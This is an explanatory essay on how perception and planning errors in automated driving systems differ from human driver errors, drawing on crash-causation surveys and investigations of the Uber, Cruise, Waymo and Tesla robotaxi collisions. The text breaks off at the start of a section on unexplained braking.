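# How machine perception errors differ in kind from human driver errors

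## The claim and the errors human drivers make

An automated driving system is hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human to watch the road. Its most visible use so far is the robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, gives this history in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

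Much of the interest in these cars comes from the harm that human drivers do. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to government figures in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles, or roughly one death in 90 million miles, so fatal mistakes are rare for any one driver and common only across a whole country. A machine that never drank or dozed off might be expected to do better. Yet automated cars have sometimes hit objects that an attentive person would have avoided, or stopped where nobody else could see a reason. Some people conclude that machine errors are a different sort of thing from human errors. As an argument, the claim runs like this:

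1. Automated driving systems lack the main human failings: they do not drink, tire or look at a phone.
2. They commit failures that an attentive person would not.
3. So their errors differ from human errors in kind, and not only in number.

If automated systems merely lacked human failings, they would make fewer errors, all of kinds that people also make. The claim is that they also make errors an attentive person would not, which would be different in kind. This depends heavily on the word "attentive", since drunk drivers also run into things in plain view. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, point out that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Such rates describe how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive. Engineers who want to compare a machine with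 a good driver instead use an attentive-driver model, which simulates an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

### How an automated driving system works

The term "automated driving system" covers only part of what the public calls self-driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, so they need no human supervision within certain places and conditions. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' SuperCruise are at Level 2, so a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

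Human failings still matter when a person has to supervise the car. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising can wear down a driver's attention. In an investigation involving Ford's partial automation, the federal accident investigator, NTSB (2026), listed alcohol-impaired driving and the limits of the driver-monitoring system among the safety issues. The argument about machine errors therefore applies to Level 4 and similar cars, but not to a Level 2 car with a drunk or bored driver.

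An automated driving system repeats a sequence of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a place, a size, a speed and a category such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. To estimate an object's speed, the software has to link what it detects now with what it detected a moment ago. Its running record of one object is called a track. Prediction extends each track into the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Meanwhile, localization works out where the car is, usually using a stored map.

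Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction from the right. Some reflected laser pulses and a patch of camera pixels become one entry on the list: a cyclist, 30 metres ahead, moving left at 5 metres a second. Prediction puts the cyclist in the car's lane two seconds from now, planning lowers the speed, and the brakes come on. In this design, planning works from the list and not from the street. An object that is missing from the list does not exist for the rest of the system. (Some developers now train one neural network to do several of the steps together. The division is still useful for describing what went wrong.)

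Perception errors come in a few basic forms. A missed obstacle, or false negative, is a real object that the system does not detect or discards as harmless. A false detection is an obstacle or threat that the system reports but that is not there. In a misclassification, the system detects an object but puts it in the wrong category, and so expects the wrong motion or harm from it. For example, software that classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian may expect a walking pace and predict a position well short of where the bicycle will be.

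The steps after perception also fail, and perception may not be the weakest part. Khan and colleagues sorted by cause the disengagement reports that companies filed with California for 2022 and 2023. A disengagement occurs when a car in a road test leaves automated mode because of a fault or because the test driver takes over. Among the reports with a known cause, prediction accounted for about 24%, planning for 21%, perception for 17%, general system faults for 17%, control for 11% and localization for 9%. The most common single problem was a wrong estimate of what another road user would do, followed by inaccurate object detection. These shares are only a rough guide, because test drivers started 86% of the disengagements, some only out of caution, and only 4% of the reports carried a distinct description of what had happened.

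Khan and colleagues expect, from the same comparison of human and machine driving tasks, that an automated system will make some of the same types of error as a driver because it also has to recognise, decide and control. They expect that it will probably add new errors too. It also faces the same ice, fog and missing lane markings.

### What investigators found at the roadside

The fullest American evidence on human driver errors is the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Its researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it, while the wreckage was undisturbed and drivers' memories were fresh. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, examined the road and the vehicles, and recorded at least 600 pieces of information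 about each crash. The national estimates are based on 5,471 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, which represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. In each one, someone had called an ambulance and at least one car, van or light truck needed towing.

The researchers treated a crash as a chain of events. Near the end of the chain comes the critical pre-crash event, the moment that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the lane line. The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. Normally each crash got only one. Where the researchers assigned it to a driver, it fell into one of these groups:

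| Type of error | Share of driver-related critical reasons | Commonest forms |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 40.6% | Inadequate surveillance (20.3%), distraction inside the vehicle (10.7%), distraction outside it (3.8%), daydreaming and other inattention (3.2%) |
| Decision | 34.1% | Too fast for conditions (8.4%), too fast for a curve (4.9%), false assumption about another's action (4.5%), illegal manoeuvre (3.8%), misjudged gap or speed (3.2%) |
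| Performance | 10.3% | Overcompensation (4.9%), poor directional control (4.7%), panic or freezing (0.3%) |
| Non-performance, or incapacity | 7.1% | Asleep (3.2%), heart attack or other physical impairment (2.4%) |
| Other or unknown | 7.9% | |

A recognition error means that the driver did not notice the hazard in time. In a decision error, the driver may have seen everything but still chose badly. In a performance error, the driver chose well but carried out the action poorly, for example by jerking the wheel back too hard after drifting onto the verge. Incapacity means that the driver was effectively unable to control the vehicle.

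Recognition errors were also the most common primary cause in an older federal sample. Khan and colleagues reproduce an analysis of 1,183 crash reports from 1991 to 1993 in which recognition errors made up 44% of primary causes and decision errors 23%. The driver's physical state, a separate category in that older scheme, made up 14% and covered alcohol, drugs, drowsiness and illness.

### The 94% figure

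In 2015 NHTSA published a two-page summary of its survey, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. The researchers had assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, a figure that became famous. They had assigned it to the vehicle in about 2% and to the road or weather in another 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. NHTSA added that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

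Many people still read it that way. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complained of organisations that cite human error as the cause of crashes, beginning with the US Transportation Secretary, and Nelson Law's *Statistically Significant* found many advocates of automated vehicles doing the same. A Maine resident told state legislators that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and argued that vehicle safety inspections do nothing for road safety. The survey is a poor basis for that argument because, as NHTSA explains, the researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail and inferred most faults from what they could see from outside.

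Two of the survey's cases show how much is lost when each crash is assigned a single critical reason. On a wet urban highway, a woman in a pickup truck changed down and accelerated to pass a minivan. The truck spun, struck a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. Its rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre, and the driver had felt the back end slip. NHTSA lists the critical reason as a driver decision error, "too fast for conditions", with the bald tyres as an associated factor. In the other case, a woman drove past a stop sign that was completely covered by leaves and branches, and hit the side of a car in the crossroads. She was on an unfamiliar route and was thinking about an appointment that evening, but NHTSA assigned the critical reason to the road. Both crashes had human and physical contributing factors, but only the first is counted in the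 94%. NHTSA concedes that the assignment can be subjective.

The earlier Indiana Tri-Level Study of 1979 used an even looser test. Shinar, who worked on it, later explained that it counted any behaviour as an error if acting differently would have prevented the accident (quoted in Visual Expert's critique of human-error statistics). By that standard, a driver errs by failing to make up for someone else's mistake or a badly designed junction.

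Even if drivers account for 94% of crashes, it does not follow that replacing them with automated systems would prevent 94% of crashes. The figure is based on who had the last chance to avoid each crash. An automated system would take over that last chance, with the same bald tyres and the same hidden sign. How many crashes it avoids would depend on how well it drives, which can't be determined by counting human failures.

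### Distraction, fatigue and alcohol

The survey is still good evidence of how people fail, as long as readers keep its omissions in mind. Distraction is the best documented of the familiar failings. Before the crash, about 18% of the drivers were doing something inside the car that was unrelated to driving, most often talking to a passenger or on a phone. The researchers could not determine whether another 23% were. The data end in 2007, before most people owned a smartphone, so they provide little evidence about messaging at the wheel.

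Fatigue contributes to crashes partly by making drivers handle the car badly. NHTSA classed about 7% of the drivers as fatigued, and 23% of those had made a performance error, usually overcompensation or poor steering, compared with 11% of drivers who were not fatigued. The survey probably understates the role of fatigue, because the researchers investigated no crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when tired people are most likely to fall asleep, and could not determine whether 28% of drivers were fatigued.

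Alcohol is not a separate category among the critical reasons. It slows reactions and loosens judgement, so a drunk driver's last failure may well be recorded as excessive speed or poor steering, and the missing night hours hide more drunk driving. But the Self-Driving Coalition, an industry group whose members included Waymo, Ford and Uber, put drunk driving at 29% of US road deaths in 2018 and distracted driving at 14%, in a statement printed by Driving Vision News. Impairment evidently matters much more in fatal crashes than in ordinary crashes where a car is towed.

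Newer figures from Great Britain show a similar pattern. *UK Road Casualties Remain Low but Serious Injuries Rise*, a summary of the official statistics by the law firm Weightmans, reports that police recorded at least one speed-related factor in 52% of fatal collisions in 2025. About two-thirds of fatal collisions involved speeding, drink or drugs, a mobile device or an unworn seatbelt. The 52% is not directly comparable with the American survey, where the two "too fast" entries made up about 13% of driver-related reasons, because the British data cover fatal collisions and allow several factors for each. An unworn seatbelt can also explain why someone died in a collision, but it seldom explains why the collision happened.

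The Department for Transport's *Guide to contributory factors for reported road casualties Great Britain* states that the British series covers 66% of the collisions that police recorded in 2024, because an officer must have attended and noted at least one factor. The department's *Road safety statistics* warns that a new set of factors prevents comparison with years before 2024. The roadside interviews of 2005 to 2007 remain the better source on what drivers did in the last seconds before a crash, but the British figures confirm that risky choices, as well as lapses, still contribute to many of the worst crashes.

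### Looking without seeing

The largest entry in the American survey, inadequate surveillance, combines drivers who failed to look with drivers who looked but did not see. The second group's mistakes, called looked-but-failed-to-see errors, matter a good deal for the comparison with machines. In these errors, the driver's eyes are on the hazard, but the driver does not notice it. *Inattentional blindness* (2018), a news release about research at the Australian National University, calls such crashes the most common type of collision involving motorcycles. It describes drivers who, in clear conditions and without other distractions, look towards an oncoming motorcycle, sometimes apparently straight at it, and pull out into its path.

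Psychologists call this effect inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is on something else. Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern, in *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, tested whether it could explain these crashes. They showed people photographs taken from a driver's point of view, with either a taxi or a motorcycle added to the scene, and asked what they had seen to find out which vehicle they missed more often. *Coming out of nowhere* (2016), an earlier conference abstract on a similar task, reports that participants detected motorcycles less often than other vehicles such as taxis, and were also more likely to say they would expect to miss a motorcycle.

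To test whether the motorcycle's small size alone explained why people missed it, Pammer and colleagues varied how threatening the scene was in two further experiments. When the motorcycle was about to cross the driver's path, people noticed it more often than in the first experiment. When a car posed the more immediate threat, they noticed the motorcycle even less often, as RevZilla's *Australian study looks at why car drivers pull in front of you* describes. The researchers think drivers rank what might matter on the road and attend first to what ranks highest, and that motorcycles rank low. They suggest that training drivers to expect motorcycles could substantially reduce such crashes.

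The experiments used photographs, which have no motion and no consequences, and the participants were not driving. The results therefore support the mechanism without showing how many real crashes it causes. They still complicate any simple contrast between people and machines. From the outside, a looked-but-failed-to-see error is very like a machine's missed obstacle, because light from the motorcycle reached the driver's eye but the driver did not perceive the motorcycle. The driver was sober, awake and looking the right way, which is most of what people mean by attentive. The two errors differ in their causes. Human attention is limited, and drivers direct it to where they have learned to expect danger. Software that processes every camera frame in full does not have to ration its attention in that way, though it can miss an object for other reasons.

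### How many crashes would remain

The premise that automated systems lack the main human failings is plainly true of drink, sleep and phones. What people usually want from it is something stronger, namely that with those failings gone most crashes would go too. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, put a number on that. They are researchers at IIHS, and they went back to the case files of more than 5,000 crashes from the federal survey. This time they recorded all the driver-related factors that had contributed to a crash, where the survey had picked one critical reason, and they sorted the factors into five groups:

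- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction, a blocked view or recognising a hazard too late;
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions;
- planning and deciding, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely;
- execution and performance, such as a wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre;
- incapacitation, through drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

They then imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself. The imagined cars perceive better than people and cannot be drunk or asleep, but they otherwise take the same risks that people take. Such cars would prevent the crashes that involved only sensing and perceiving factors, 23% of the total, and those that involved an incapacitated driver, another 10%. The other 67% could still happen. Planning and deciding factors figured in 41% of all crashes, execution in 23% and predicting in 17%;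 the three add up to more than 67% because one crash can have several factors. (Press reports from June 2020, such as Axios' *Parsing Autonomous Vehicle claims* (2020), give slightly different early figures: 24% for sensing and perceiving, and 34% preventable.)

The institute credits better perception with preventing just the 23% of crashes caused by perception errors alone, although the federal researchers had put recognition errors at 41% of driver-related critical reasons. The 23% excludes a driver who was looking at a phone and also speeding. Perfect perception would quite possibly have prevented that crash, since a crash with two contributing factors often needs both, so the estimate of one-third looks too low in this respect. It is also generous, because it assumes that the machines make no errors of their own. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*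 (2020) acknowledges that preventing even one-third would take sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never malfunctioned. The estimate therefore leaves out the missed obstacles, false detections and misclassifications that the claim about machine errors covers.

The industry objected to a different assumption on the day the study came out. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of developers and advocacy groups, replied that besides the advantages of perception and sobriety, an automated car can be programmed never to speed or break traffic law (PAVE, 2020). The study blamed speeding for 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres for 15%. Adding these to the early figure of 34% raises the preventable share to 72%. The institute had worried that passengers in a hurry might want their cars to drive like people. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving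 Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the coalition's answer that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

The two sides are closer on this point than the headlines suggested. Mueller and colleagues described what would happen if designers copied human preferences, not what automated cars would actually do, and they advised against copying them. The coalition's reply amounts to a promise that designers will follow that advice. However, its sum is shaky. Some drivers will have been speeding and making an illegal manoeuvre at once, so adding the two shares counts those crashes twice. The coalition also assumes that a speeding driver's crash would not have happened at a lawful speed, whatever else had gone wrong. The coalition itself called estimates of this sort "fundamentally speculative" in a blog post quoted in Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers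 Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crashes* (2020).

A posted speed limit is easy to write into software, but a rule against driving "too fast for conditions" is much harder, because the car must first work out how wet the road is, how much grip the tyres have, and who might step out from behind a van. The pickup driver with the bald tyres may have been under the limit when she lost control. IIHS therefore wants automated cars to do more than obey the law. They should also allow for uncertainty about other road users, for instance by driving more slowly than a person would in poor visibility or where there are many pedestrians.

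Results on the road have so far been better than the one-third estimate would suggest. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. This does not prove the coalition's estimate right, because a lower overall crash rate does not show which errors have been eliminated or whether new ones have appeared. A computer cannot get drunk or fall asleep, but it will avoid speeding only if its designers want it to. Even by the coalition's estimate, 28% of crashes would remain, including those in which a driver saw the other car clearly but guessed wrong about what it would do.

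## Obstacles an automated system misses or misreads

Automated cars make errors of their own, although the IIHS estimate that a third of crashes would disappear assumed they make none. The hardest errors to understand are collisions with something in plain view, such as a pole, a chain or a person walking across an open road. In the best-documented cases, no part of the car had broken. The sensors detected the object, but the software mishandled their readings.

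### How software loses an obstacle

Sensors detect many things a car should ignore, including spray, exhaust fumes, blowing leaves and stray reflections. To keep the car from braking constantly, developers program the software to discard weak or brief readings as noise and to treat some objects as harmless to drive through or over. No filter does this perfectly. A filter strong enough to remove steam will occasionally remove a solid object too, but weakening it will make the car brake for steam.

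The software must also classify each object that passes the filter. Developers train it on labelled examples of objects such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and an object unlike any of the examples may end up in a catch-all group for unknown objects. A person walking beside a bicycle, for instance, looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The software may locate an unknown object exactly, but the car's response depends on a rule that the developers chose, which might be to brake for anything in the road ahead, or to treat the object as fixed and steer past it.

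Sometimes the system keeps changing how it classifies an object. If the software starts a new track whenever the label changes, it discards the object's tracking history and any speed it had measured.

An automated car can hit an object even when it has labelled the object correctly. The planning software compares possible paths by giving each one a penalty, which rises with the harm the path might do. Hitting a person carries an enormous penalty and brushing a twig carries almost none. If the software sets the penalty for hitting an object too low, the car may drive into it despite having located it precisely.

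Sensors on the roof cannot detect what is beneath the car. A driver who feels a bump just after a pedestrian drops out of view will infer that someone may be under the wheels, but software will do so only if its developers have provided for it.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

Several of these failures occurred together in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was travelling at about 44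 mph in a 45 mph zone and reported no sensor or system failures.

The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It kept detecting her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the system expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
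| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but she is now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

This pattern resulted from how Uber had written the software. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions in predicting a new path. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", and treated it as stationary and harmless unless it lay directly in the car's path. So each time the woman's label changed, the system generally predicted that she would stay where she was.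 When the label held for a moment, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. No prediction put her in the car's path until the last 1.2 seconds.

A person watching the road would have seen the shape ahead moving steadily from left to right, even if unsure whether it was a cyclist, a pedestrian or a shopping trolley.

Correctly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have saved her either. Uber's software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could have inferred from her measured speed that she was crossing, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

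About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her on the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she had moved too far across for that, and the system detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, a deliberate pause that Uber called "action suppression". Uber was worried that false detections would trigger violent manoeuvres, so the pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. No alarm sounded to tell the operator that the pause had begun.

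When the pause ended, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Uber had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. That was more time than remained even when the emergency began. The system therefore sounded an alert and started a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had lost a little speed, mainly because it was preparing for a planned right turn.

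The system had already lost more time before the delay in braking that gets much of the attention in this case. Under the same braking limits, a car traveling at 45 mph needs roughly 140 feet to stop, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Uber's car was still about 243 feet from the point of impact when 3.9 seconds remained. If the system had predicted at that moment that the woman would keep walking, the car could have stopped within those limits.

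Uber changed all of this before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

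Volvo also simulated the crash with the car's factory emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally. Even so, the simulations suggest that 2018 technology could have detected her in time. The failure came from design choices that engineers reversed within nine months.

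### The safety driver's part

The operator made a more familiar mistake. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

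The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site and could see a colleague, dressed in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer knew what to look for, so that distance overstates how far away the operator could have seen the woman, but the operator would have needed much less. Investigators who visited at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than the dashboard video suggests. The woman appears on the video only about two seconds before impact.

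The crash therefore resulted from two separate errors. The system registered the woman's position for 5.6 seconds but did not identify that she was crossing, and the operator, whose job was to catch such errors, was not looking. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

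Classifying the Tempe crash raises a problem similar to the one with the 94% figure. The operator had the last chance to prevent the collision, so anyone who sorts crashes by probable cause would classify it as human error. But the system would have failed in much the same way with no one in the seat, and in a driverless car that failure would have been enough to cause the collision. An attentive person would probably not have made the same error, so it also meets the second premise of the claim about machine errors.

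### Poles, chains and gates

American manufacturers report safety defects to NHTSA in recall filings. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company may have installed before it files. Companies write the filings themselves and can be terse about causes, but for several collisions the filings are the best account available.

One of them concerns an object that the software detected and then discounted. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers aboard was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions held at once:

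- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it;
- nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo's filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates the harm that hitting an object would do. Such a score is useful because a car should not swerve into the next lane to avoid a paper bag. Here the software scored a wooden post as if it were flimsy. Human drivers also hit poles, but usually because they did not notice the pole or misjudged the distance, and rarely because they thought it was soft.

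In most places the map would have made up for the wrong score. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested in a blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It hit the pole because it pulled over into a space that the map showed as safe. Koopman also asked how a low score for utility poles had got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which the filing does not explain.

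Waymo updated the software on all 672 affected cars by 3 June 2024, and by 6 June they were all using a corrected map. According to The Robot Report, a robotics news site, Waymo said the new software corrected the low score itself.

Chains and gate arms are difficult because they are thin, hang clear of the ground and reflect little of a laser pulse, so a filter could plausibly remove them as noise. It is uncertain whether this happened in Waymo's collisions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, which could mean either a missed obstacle or a planning error.

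When NHTSA questioned Waymo in May 2024, it cited seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo had already been working on the problem, and it installed improved software across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The recall of 1,212 vehicles followed in May 2025 and required no further work. Waymo says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the 16 occurred on 11 December 2024, during the rollout, and the filing does not state which software version that car was running.

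### A pedestrian under the car

The most serious of these cases arose because the sensors could not see something properly. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned a root-cause analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and filed a redacted version with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

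A human driver hit the woman first. She had walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, where a Nissan struck her at about 22 mph without braking beforehand. The Nissan's driver later fled. The Cruise car had been tracking her for more than half a minute and had labelled her correctly. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan pointed to a possible collision, but the software checked only whether either of them would obstruct the Cruise car, not whether they might hit each other.

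The Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane, and the car began to classify and track her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, although it was no longer accurately tracking her as a pedestrian. The car treated unknown objects more cautiously than Uber's did, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, counts this caution among the things that went right.

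The car braked too late to prevent the impact, and opinions differ on how much to blame the system. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely only by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in the lane. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the industry promotes its cars on the strength of superhuman reactions, yet this one took about half a second to send a braking command. The system had also detected the pedestrian stuck in traffic and then being hit a few feet away, but had treated neither event as a warning. Koopman is right that the system could have done better, but on Exponent's figures, it isn't clear that an attentive driver would have avoided the first impact.

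The car's next action is a clearer example. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic, depending partly on which side had been hit. It determined the side from the position of the nearest tracked object just before contact. By then the car's body was blocking the lidar's view of almost all of the woman except one raised leg, so the recorded position was wrong. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

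The car had stopped for about a twentieth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should have ended, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot. The car drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them. The car stopped because her body resisted the movement of the wheels, and the software misread the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a mechanical problem.

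Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. It also found that the unstable label had not caused the dragging, because the software treated every struck object other than a vehicle as if it might be a person. The relevant error was the wrong position. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The bump and the missing pedestrian are enough for a driver to know this without seeing under the car.

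*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the car as in essence forgetting the woman twice, first after the Nissan hit her and again after the car itself ran her over. It suggests a simple precaution: after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for confirmation from remote assistance before it moves. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

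Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the car would have stayed where it was with the new software. The company estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. An error that rare would be very hard to find by test driving, but a large fleet would eventually encounter it.

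### Detecting an obstacle and driving on

A robotaxi can also hit an obstacle that it has apparently perceived well enough. In August 2026, an unsupervised Tesla robotaxi turned right in Austin, Texas, and came to a row of bollards closing off part of the road. In a video described in The Driven's *Not quite impeccable*, the car stopped, pulsed its brakes, and then squeezed between two of the bollards, hitting them. No one was injured. Reddit users who identified the intersection wrote that the bollards had been there for at least three years.

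The article first describes the car as failing to recognise the bollards, but then reports that people who had watched the video thought it had detected them and stopped for them. The second account fits the car's behaviour better, because a car that halts in front of an obstacle has very probably detected it. The failure is therefore more likely to be in planning, since the car took a bad path forward instead of reversing out. This is an inference from a video, however. The software might have stopped detecting the bollards while the car stood there, or revised its estimate of how solid they were, and only Tesla's own data could show what happened.

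Recall filings describe other errors that arose after detection. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) concerns software that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles move, which Cruise fixed in March 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

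In some of these cases the car detected the obstacle but misjudged it, although to a bystander they all look like a failure to see. Better sensors would not help a car that detects a flood and keeps going. People also drive into flood water they can see, so misjudging its depth is a recognisably human mistake, but giving a utility pole a low damage score is not.

### How often automated cars hit objects

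The cases described so far are known because someone investigated them, so they cannot show how common such collisions are. NHTSA has broader data because it has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented the agency's review of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In each, a Level 4 or 5 system had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

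Of these, 1,437 involved light vehicles such as cars and vans. In 144 of the light-vehicle crashes, or 10%, the automated vehicle ran forward into something other than moving traffic:

| What the vehicle hit | No safety driver | Safety driver, system engaged | Safety driver, system not engaged at impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary or other object | 88 | 14 | 9 | 111 (77%) |
| Pedestrian or animal | 15 | 4 | 2 | 21 (15%) |
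| Parked vehicle | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 (8%) |
| Total | 106 | 21 | 17 | 144 |

The objects included fallen debris, chains, cables, automatic gate arms and speed bumps. In one case, a car drove over debris that lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. In another, a car in a parking lot hit a chain hanging across its path.

The review does not include mileage, so it cannot provide a crash rate, and Espeland states that it makes no safety claims. The number of reported light-vehicle crashes rose from 65 in the second half of 2021 to 495 in 2024, but the fleets were driving many more miles by then. There is also no human figure to compare with the 77%, because people often run over debris and scrape speed bumps but seldom report it. An attentive driver would have hit some of the 111 objects too, and the counts do not separate objects the system failed to detect from those it detected and hit anyway.

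The driverless vehicles in the review seem to have had much more trouble with thin, low or rare objects than with parked cars. They ran into only three parked cars in four years, although parked cars line many of the streets where robotaxis work. Chains across parking lots are far less common, yet Waymo alone reported 16 collisions with chains and gates over roughly half that time. Developers have more examples of cars than of any other kind of object, and cars are also large and solid enough for every sensor to register.

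## Braking, stopping and waiting for no visible reason

Automated cars also make the opposite mistake. They brake on empty roads and wait at junctions long after other drivers have gone. When onlookers say that a car stopped without cause, they mean that they could not see one. The system always has a cause, usually one of these:

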